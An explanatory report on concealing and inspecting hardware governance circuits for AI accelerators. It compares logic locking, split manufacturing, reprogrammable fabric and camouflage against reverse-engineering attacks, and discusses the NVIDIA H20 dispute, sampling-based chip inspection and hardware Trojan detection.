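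Later schemes such as TTLock changed the original circuit so that it fails on one secret input pattern, then added a second circuit that corrects the failure if the key is right. But the software that produces the netlist leaves traces of the secret pattern in the netlist's structure, and attackers look for those traces instead of running tests. In Aksoy and colleagues' experiments, a structural attack took at most seven minutes to defeat Anti-SAT and from two and a half minutes to six hours to defeat TTLock.

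Some designers used real ciphers. In one scheme, the key goes into an AES circuit whose outputs control the XOR and XNOR gates. The solver can't work backwards through AES, so Aksoy and colleagues cut the cipher out of the netlist and treated its outputs as the unknown key. They recovered the original circuits in three to 11 hours.

Their replacement combines the small cipher SIMON with TTLock, and uses lookup tables to hide the boundary between the cipher and the rest of the circuit. None of the attacks they tried succeeded within three days on one server. That is encouraging, but an adversary targeting a governance circuit could spend months and rent thousands of servers, and outsiders have had little time to attack the scheme.

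| | Smallest of the four circuits | Largest of the four circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra area | 106% | 1.6% |
| Extra delay | 73% | 62% |
| Power compared with the original | 11 times | 2 times |

These figures come from synthesis with a 65 nm library, not from finished chips. If a NAND gate takes about 1.4 square micrometres at that node, Petrie's 10,000-gate block is close in size to another of the four circuits, which grew by 70%. That much growth would be acceptable for one security processor but would take up a lot of chip area if repeated across thousands of blocks.

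Attacks that need no working chip have also improved. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that such attacks now dominate the research. One of them, MuxLink, predicts the hidden connections in multiplexer-based locks with up to 100% accuracy. A graph neural network can also identify the type of a circuit that is still locked, so locking may not even prevent an adversary from finding the governance circuit.

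Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the design. They rewrite the circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, encrypt the list of gate types with AES, and build the resulting scrambled circuit. A second circuit then corrects its outputs. They tested the scheme only against attackers without a working chip. According to their equations, a wrong key can only invert some of the outputs, so anyone with a working chip could use a single test to find which outputs to invert.

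Locking has a further weakness on a governance chip, because the key has to be stored on the chip. IOActive has already read a 128-bit secret from antifuses at 40 nm, and *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) warns that a leaked key may expose the entire design. It also notes that many schemes depend on satisfiability problems being hard, so better solving methods would weaken them. Locking would add a secret shared by every chip to a licensing circuit that otherwise needs none. A leak of that secret wouldn't let anyone forge a licence, but it would end the concealment on every chip.

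### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second, trusted foundry adds the rest. The first foundry sees the cells but not all of the connections between them. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the idea to the US defence research agency DARPA in about 2006, and that IARPA later funded much of the work.

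The first foundry can guess many of the missing wires, because design software places connected cells close together. An attack from 2013 joined each loose end to the nearest plausible partner and got 96% of the connections right on average, in circuits of up to about 3,500 gates. A more elaborate attack recovered only 17% in a circuit of 94,000 gates, and another recovered about 5% in a circuit of 847,000 gates. The experiments split the chips at different layers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a governance circuit of 10,000 gates is closer in size to the circuits where the 2013 attack succeeded.

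The solver attack also works here, treating each missing wire as a switch with many possible settings, and it recovered a working equivalent of the 94,000-gate circuit. A designer can make guessing harder by moving more wires above the split. For one circuit of about 3,500 gates, this reduced the share of correct guesses from 98% to zero but increased area by 17% and power by 9%. Perez and Pagliarini found no agreement on how secure the technique is, partly because researchers test it on such different circuits.

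Split manufacturing has worked on real chips. One team made 130 nm test chips with GlobalFoundries in Singapore and IBM in Vermont, and another made a 65 nm chip. The reported performance loss was about 5%, with almost no faults. But the two factories must use compatible processes, and competing foundries rarely want to cooperate.

Packages with several dies make the split easier. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes hiding important connections in the interposer, a base that carries wires between small dies, so the foundries that make the dies never see those connections. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) adds that a stack of dies lets a designer divide a circuit into more than two parts. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) combines the split with locking, so that the lower layers contain a locked circuit and the upper layers unlock it.

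Split manufacturing does not hide the design from someone who takes apart a finished chip, because the chip contains all the layers. It could still stop an employee of the foundry that makes the lower layers from leaking the full layout file. At a mature node, though, a designer who can find a trusted foundry for the upper layers may be able to have the whole chip made there, which is simpler and keeps the design away from the untrusted foundry.

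### Reprogrammable fabric

A designer can also leave the sensitive logic out of the silicon by using an embedded FPGA, a block of programmable lookup tables and switches inside an ordinary chip. A four-input lookup table stores 16 bits, so it can implement any of 65,536 functions. The designer replaces a module, such as the licensing circuit's state machine, with this block and loads a configuration file after manufacture. An analyst who photographs the die can see the tables and switches but not the function they were configured to perform.

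*ARIANNA* (2025) describes the approach as more secure than logic locking but more expensive. An analyst with a working chip can still treat every configuration bit as an unknown and run the solver. In *NuRedact*, Das, Azar and Kamali (2026) tried this on ten small modules, each in a fabric shaped to fit it. The solver recovered two simple adders, one in just over two hours and the other in just over 11, and ran out of time or memory on the other eight modules.

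The number of configuration bits was a poor predictor of how hard a circuit was to break. The attacks broke two adders with 915 and 937 bits but failed on a comparator with 861. The researchers ran the attacks on a desktop processor with 32 GB of memory, so the eight failures are weak evidence of what a government could do. Other attacks produce only an approximate answer. *ARIANNA* cites one that gets 10–20% of the configuration wrong, which might be accurate enough to copy an image filter but probably not to explain a state machine.

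Fabric takes up a lot of space. Das and colleagues reduced one module's fabric by more than 80% by removing unused parts, but it still took up about 0.35 mm² in a 130 nm library. Their fabric for a processor's control logic took up about 0.31 mm². If area shrinks with the square of the node label, which is a rough assumption, the control-logic fabric would take up about 0.014 mm² at 28 nm, which is larger than one of Petrie's entire blocks. A thousand copies would take up about 14 mm², or about 2% of a die the size of NVIDIA's GM200.

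*REDACTOR* (2025) measured the overhead of replacing modules in a neural-network accelerator with fabric. One module's area increased by about 30%, its power by 15% and its delay by 25%. The area of two other modules increased by 107% to 192%, depending on the fabric. The overhead was worst for a very small state machine, and the paper advises against using fabric for such small modules. A licensing circuit's control logic is such a module, but the overhead might be tolerable if the chip needs only one copy.

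Companies already sell embedded FPGAs for use in real chips, although Das and colleagues only synthesised theirs. Their tests assume that the attacker can't get the configuration file. If the file is encrypted, the decryption key has to stay secret instead, and a configuration that is the same on every chip is as exposed as a shared key.

Unlike the other techniques, reconfigurable fabric lets the maker change the hidden logic after a leak without replacing the chips. But the update mechanism then needs as much protection as the licence check, since anyone who can load their own configuration can remove the check.

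### What each technique offers a governance circuit

| Technique | What it slows | Effect of a mature node | Hides the design from the foundry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged cells | Recognising cells | Weaker, because contacts are larger and easier to compare | No, unless someone sets the functions after manufacture |
| Logic locking | Understanding the netlist | Logic unaffected, but researchers have read stored secrets at 40 nm | Partly, until the foundry gets a working chip |
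| Split manufacturing | Nothing, once the chip is finished | Easier to arrange, but a trusted factory may be able to make the whole chip | Partly, from the first foundry only |
| Reprogrammable fabric | Understanding the netlist | More expensive, because the fabric takes up more of the chip | Yes, until the configuration leaks or the foundry gets a working chip |

Reprogrammable fabric looks most useful for a separate guarantee processor, which needs only one copy of the control logic. Covert gates could add some work for the analyst while taking up little extra area. Neither technique would suit a design with thousands of licence-checking blocks, because an adversary has to understand only one block even though the designer has to disguise them all.

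It is hard to say how much time these techniques would add, because the studies mostly measure how long a solver runs on a clean netlist, not how long a laboratory needs with a real chip. Imaging errors would make the solver's task harder, since one wrong wire can contradict the working chip's outputs and leave no valid answer. A designer might reasonably hope for extra weeks or months against a commercial laboratory, but shouldn't promise a regulator a specific delay.

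The specialists Hepp and colleagues interviewed didn't clearly favour any type of countermeasure. Average ratings ranged only from 0.41 to 0.48 across design-stage measures such as camouflage and locking, detection after manufacture, and measures such as split manufacturing and restricted access. The scoring system therefore records whether a countermeasure exists but not which one.

Camouflaging a governance circuit also makes it harder for an honest inspector to approve, because the designer deliberately adds more cells that look alike but have different functions. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of such cells at the three older nodes as well as at 28 nm. They advise designers of sensitive chips to avoid these pairs, because a malicious foundry could swap one cell for the other unnoticed, and they expect that avoiding them would have very little effect on area or performance.

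If a circuit uses logic locking or reconfigurable fabric, an inspector needs the key or configuration file as well as images of the chip, and has to confirm that the chips in use contain the same key or configuration. The designer can share these secrets with inspectors, but a treaty might require sharing them with a rival government, which is probably the adversary these techniques were meant to slow down.

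## Using the same methods to inspect chips for hidden changes

Delayering and imaging also let a buyer, a regulator or a rival state check that a chip contains the agreed governance circuit and no hidden circuits. Inspectors use the same tools as adversaries, so chips that are easier to reverse engineer are generally easier to inspect.

### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip it had designed for China to stay within US export controls. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator asked NVIDIA for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*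 adds that the regulator pointed to the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May.

NVIDIA replied within a week with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the post's author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber states that NVIDIA's chips contain none of the three and argues that a secret way in would help hackers. He cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Reber recommends "independent validation" of products in general, but the post doesn't offer the regulator a layout file or an inspection.

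China could open an H20 without NVIDIA's permission because Chinese companies had already bought many of them. But the H20 belongs to the same 5 nm-class generation as the H100. Without a layout file, Chinese analysts would have had to recover and understand an unknown design with tens of billions of transistors.

Even with the layout file, a comparison would have settled only part of the dispute, because it shows only whether the factory built what the designer drew. The suspect here was the designer, NVIDIA, and if it had drawn a kill switch, the chip would still match the file. A buyer in China's position has to review the design as well as inspect the chip.

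### The procedure

Several proposals for AI agreements combine the two checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), international inspectors evaluate the design, then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match it. Petrie recommends much the same for the embedded off-switch. In outline, an inspection could work like this:

1. The designer publishes the layout file or puts it in escrow, where only agreed inspectors can read it. Everyone records a digital fingerprint of the file, so nobody can swap it later.
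2. Inspectors review the design. They look for the agreed circuit, any route around it, and anything that has no business being there.
3. They draw chips at random.
4. A laboratory opens those chips and images them.
5. Software compares the images with the layout and lists the differences. Inspectors re-examine each one, on a second chip if necessary, until they can explain it.

The first obstacle is getting access to the layout file. Flashbots is a blockchain research company that wants chips whose users needn't trust the manufacturer. Its essay *ZTEE* explains that factories forbid their customers to publish layouts because a layout reveals details of the factory's process. At the time of the essay, the most advanced process with openly published design data was 130 nm, but Flashbots thought some factories might realistically open 28 nm processes within two years.

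Escrow avoids publishing the layout, but somebody has to choose the inspectors. Flashbots suggests a committee that the factory trusts with the layout file, which works as long as one member is honest. Rival states would presumably each want to appoint their own inspectors. A cryptographic proof that an image of the chip matches a secret layout is a more ambitious option, but it might require too much computation.

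A designer may not have to reveal much for the comparison. The layout files that Puschner and colleagues released with their images contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. An inspector can use them to look for added and replaced cells, but not to check the wiring or review the design.

The manufacturer must not control the random draw. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips by unique identifier from a list the inspected state has already declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that they could also take samples midway through production. The upper metal layers might not have been added by then, so the laboratory would not have to remove them. The manufacturer could still make changes afterwards, so inspectors would need some finished chips too.

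A dispute over the result could be hard to settle because the inspection destroys the chip. Flashbots points out that nothing ties a set of microscope images to a particular chip, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer. If the change is in the masks, the other side can open another chip from the batch and look in the same place. If the change affects only one chip, nobody can repeat the finding, so the two sides would be wise to do the imaging together.

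### Why a known layout makes the work easier

An inspector who has the layout only has to check whether each part of the chip matches it, while someone recovering an unknown design has to identify every cell and follow every wire.

The recognition software makes about 220 mistakes in a 10,000-gate block. An adversary can't tell where they are, but an inspector who has the layout gets a list of about 220 places where the image disagrees with it. An error would hide a real change only if it fell on the altered wire and made it look like the original.

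The inspector can also skip work that an adversary has to do. The Bochum team found most of its planted changes by imaging only the layer that contains the cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the team's 517 false alarms, according to Puschner and colleagues, and a clean room would prevent many of these.

The later re-analysis by Dorschel and colleagues cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. Their software ran on a laptop, and they estimate two to four hours of manual review per chip. On the 65 nm chip, however, their method raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the original method, because it misclassified bright specks as vias. The two methods fail for different reasons, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using them together.

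### How many chips to open

If a fraction p of the chips in a large batch contain a change, and inspectors open n of them at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, (1 − p)^n must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
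|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The values in the 95% column are approximately 3 ÷ p. Batch size hardly matters for large batches, but sampling a small batch can use up a substantial share of its chips. If ten chips in a batch of 1,000 were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 258.

The formula assumes that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip when it opens one. If it recognises only half of them, the number of samples in the 1% row rises from 299 to 598. This correction works only if the misses are random, such as those caused by dust in the wrong place. If the microscope can't show the change, opening more chips doesn't help.

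A change in the masks requires far fewer samples because it appears on every chip the factory prints from them. One well-imaged chip can reveal it, and two or three guard against errors caused by dust. Small chips complicate this because a mask can cover about 860 mm², enough for more than 80 copies of a 10 mm² security chip, and a malicious factory could alter just one of the copies. Only about 1.25% of the chips would contain the change, and inspectors drawing finished chips at random would need 239 samples. If they could take a whole wafer before the factory saws it up, they could instead check one chip from each position on the mask.

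At the Bochum rate, imaging the cell layer of one 10 mm² chip made at 28 nm takes about 370 hours, or $37,000 at $100 an hour. Imaging 299 such chips would take one microscope more than 12 years and cost about $11 million. For accelerators, the chips themselves would add about $9 million. Sampling at that scale makes sense only if inspectors run a cheaper check first or image just the small areas that matter most.

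The smallest share of altered chips that inspectors need to detect depends on the threat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* considers states that have many non-compliant chips. If 1% of a data centre's 10,000 accelerators escape a licensing rule, their owner gains little, because only 100 chips are unrestricted. For a buyer worried about sabotage, a single altered chip in the wrong machine may matter, and random sampling is nearly useless against that threat. Flashbots suggests assigning finished chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer can't aim an altered chip at a particular customer.

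Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can clear a batch by sampling it but can't clear the individual chips that go into use. Steffen Becker, one of the Bochum researchers, told COMPAMED that checking a few random samples can show that a Trojan in the batch is very unlikely, but can't guarantee that the chips are clean. He thought the effort worthwhile only where there is already a concrete suspicion. A treaty might justify it more often than ordinary commerce does, because the parties to a treaty are permanently suspicious of each other.

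### What inspection can miss

Some changes don't show up under a microscope. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this with Ibex, an open-source processor core. They prepared complete layouts at 65 and 28 nm, then swapped three cells in the 65 nm layout and two in the 28 nm layout for cells with the opposite output and an identical or nearly identical pattern of vias. The wiring didn't have to change. In both cases, the processor then gave every program full privileges, so any program could read protected keys or bypass firmware checks.

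They didn't manufacture these chips, but the layouts used the same cell libraries as the Bochum chips, so they could tell from existing images what an inspector would see. Exposing the lowest metal layer wouldn't help much, because the contacts of such pairs can be in the same places there too.

The change in the demonstration was always active, which makes it less alarming. Anyone who tried to run a forbidden operation would notice that it worked. Similarly, a tester could send a licensing circuit an invalid licence and see whether the chip accepted it. A Trojan that waits for a secret trigger would pass such tests, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to need many more swapped cells.

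Avoiding lookalike cells barely affects a design's area, power or timing. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five indistinguishable pairs at 28 nm, the design's area increased by 0.013% and its power by 0.022%, and its timing worsened by 0.047%. A malicious factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain a lookalike for that cell to replace. An agreement could require every governance circuit to avoid lookalike cells.

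Other gaps are harder to close:

- **Dopant changes.** As with camouflaged cells, an inspector would need slower, more expensive imaging to see them.
- **Firmware.** Two identical chips can behave differently if they run different software, and a maker could add a kill switch in an update long after the inspection.
- **Copied keys.** If the factory writes an attestation key into the chip, it can keep a copy. The chip looks exactly as it should, and whoever has the copy can sign in its name.
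- **Substitution.** The chips in the sample may be genuine while the one in the data centre is not.

Attestation can address the firmware problem, but the signatures would come from the inspected party's own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a hardware back door could compromise tests run on those chips. Inspectors would have to image the attestation circuit before they could rely on its signatures.

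Flashbots recommends that each chip generate its own keys with a random number generator and store them in a memory that nothing else can write to. Inspectors can confirm, first in the layout and then in the images, that the only wires into the memory come from the generator. If a factory supplied the keys instead, inspectors couldn't check whether it had kept a copy.

Substitution is a problem even for people who only want to store their passwords safely. In Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang complains that makers of security chips give users no way to inspect them, so nobody can tell a real one from a fake. Checking the chip that is actually in use requires a method that doesn't destroy it.

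### Checks that leave the chip working

Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes how to photograph a chip from the back with infrared light while the chip is still attached to its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can still detect weakly. At 1,000 nm, such a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and a 0.3 mm layer of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the signal is about 100 times weaker than in ordinary photography. A longer exposure can make up for this loss.

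The long wavelength limits how much detail the images can show. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) puts the limit at about 750 nm with a good ordinary lens. Pressing a small silicon hemisphere against the back of the chip improves this to 100–150 nm, but scanning a whole chip with conventional equipment could then take several hours to tens of days.

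| Method | Finest detail | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared, ordinary lens | about 750 nm | Yes |
| Infrared, silicon lens in contact | 100–150 nm | Yes, but the back must be accessible |
| X-ray at a synchrotron | about 4 nm in a tiny sample | Not if someone has to cut the sample out |
| Electron microscope | a few nanometres | No |

The finest wires at 28 nm repeat every 90 nm, so infrared can't trace them even with the better lens. Metal also blocks the light, which hides the upper layers. An inspector can still see roughly how much circuitry there is and where. Flashbots estimates that a trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors. At the density of NVIDIA's 28 nm GM200, 400 transistors fill a square about 5.5 micrometres wide, which is about seven times the width of the smallest spot an ordinary lens can distinguish.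 At an H100's density, they would fill a square less than three spots wide. A factory could also scatter the gates, and some Trojans are far smaller. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* describes A2, a 2016 Trojan that needs as little as one gate.

Memory is easier to check. Bunnie Studios reports that infrared images can set an upper limit on the amount of RAM in a chip, because even the smallest RAM blocks are far larger than the finest detail the images can resolve. Huang applies this to the Baochip-1x, whose design code is public. A user can count the blocks to confirm that the chip has no hidden RAM where malicious software could survive a reset.

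Infrared inspection needs a clear view of the back of the chip, but the protective enclosures described earlier block that view with wire mesh or epoxy. Inspectors could examine the chip before sealing the enclosure, but the next inspector would then have to trust the seal.

X-rays can pass through the metal as well. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of about 4 nm on a tiny piece of a commercial chip. A related technique has imaged a region about 40 micrometres across in a flat chip at about 19 nm, which would be more than enough for 28 nm wiring. But inspecting a whole 10 mm² chip would mean imaging about 8,000 regions of that size. Both techniques need a synchrotron, and very few countries have one that can do this work. X-rays might already be practical for double-checking a single suspicious spot.

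Electrical measurements are cheaper. A Trojan may slightly change a chip's power use or timing, so a tester can look for one by comparing the chip with a "golden" chip, one known to be clean. *COVERT* (2026) notes that most such methods need a golden chip or access to the design, and that buyers of off-the-shelf chips have neither. A sampling programme could supply the golden chips. Inspectors would record each sample's electrical behaviour before opening it, and if the images showed nothing wrong, they could use the recording as a reference for checking chips in service. Normal variation between chips would still hide a very small change.

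### Mature nodes for the parts that everyone has to trust

According to Flashbots, denser chips are harder to tamper with, but their small features also make Trojans harder to find. One response is to keep the accelerator on an advanced node and build the part that enforces or reports on the rules as a separate chip at 28 nm or above.

The best argument for this is that every party can check the result. China can manufacture and inspect 28 nm chips without anyone's permission, and so can many smaller countries with access to a good university laboratory. A single microscope could image ten layers of a 10 mm² chip in about five months, while an H100-sized accelerator would take more than 30 years even if its features were as easy to image.

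An advanced process node doesn't stop a factory from adding a back door, either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues) describes a contest at 7 nm in which 23 designers tried to leave no room for extra circuits and three attackers tried to insert some. The designers spent about three times as many hours as the attackers, but even their best layouts remained open to some of the attacks. Unlike an owner's alterations, a back door from the factory can affect every chip at once and leaves no sign of later tampering.

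One argument against a separate security chip is that the owner has years to attack it. Common ion-beam tools can edit circuits at 28 nm, and researchers have already read keys out of antifuses at 40 nm. A separate chip is also cheap to practise on. And inspecting it doesn't rule out a kill switch or a way around the controls among the billions of transistors in the accelerator next to it. China's complaint about the H20 would have been just as strong if NVIDIA had put a fully inspectable 40 nm security chip on the same board.

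States may need the mature node to inspect chips less than its advocates suppose. Private laboratories already examine 7 nm-class chips, and a governance circuit takes up very little of a die, so larger states could probably image that circuit on an advanced accelerator. Smaller countries couldn't, and the rest of the die would remain unchecked.

For export controls, the physical argument seems stronger because the owner is the adversary, nobody will inspect a smuggled chip, and the exporting country mostly trusts its own designers. The governance circuit therefore belongs on the accelerator's own die, although this makes foreign buyers more suspicious.

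For a treaty between rivals, inspectability probably matters more. Neither side will accept a circuit that it can't check, and both have agreed to inspections, so a tamper-evident enclosure can make up for much of the physical weakness. The parties would still need some assurance about the accelerators. If inspectability is the priority, 40 nm may be a better choice than 28 nm. Of the four cell libraries that Dorschel and colleagues studied, the 40 nm library had the fewest highly similar pairs of cells and the 28 nm library had the most, although four libraries are too few to show that this holds for other factories.
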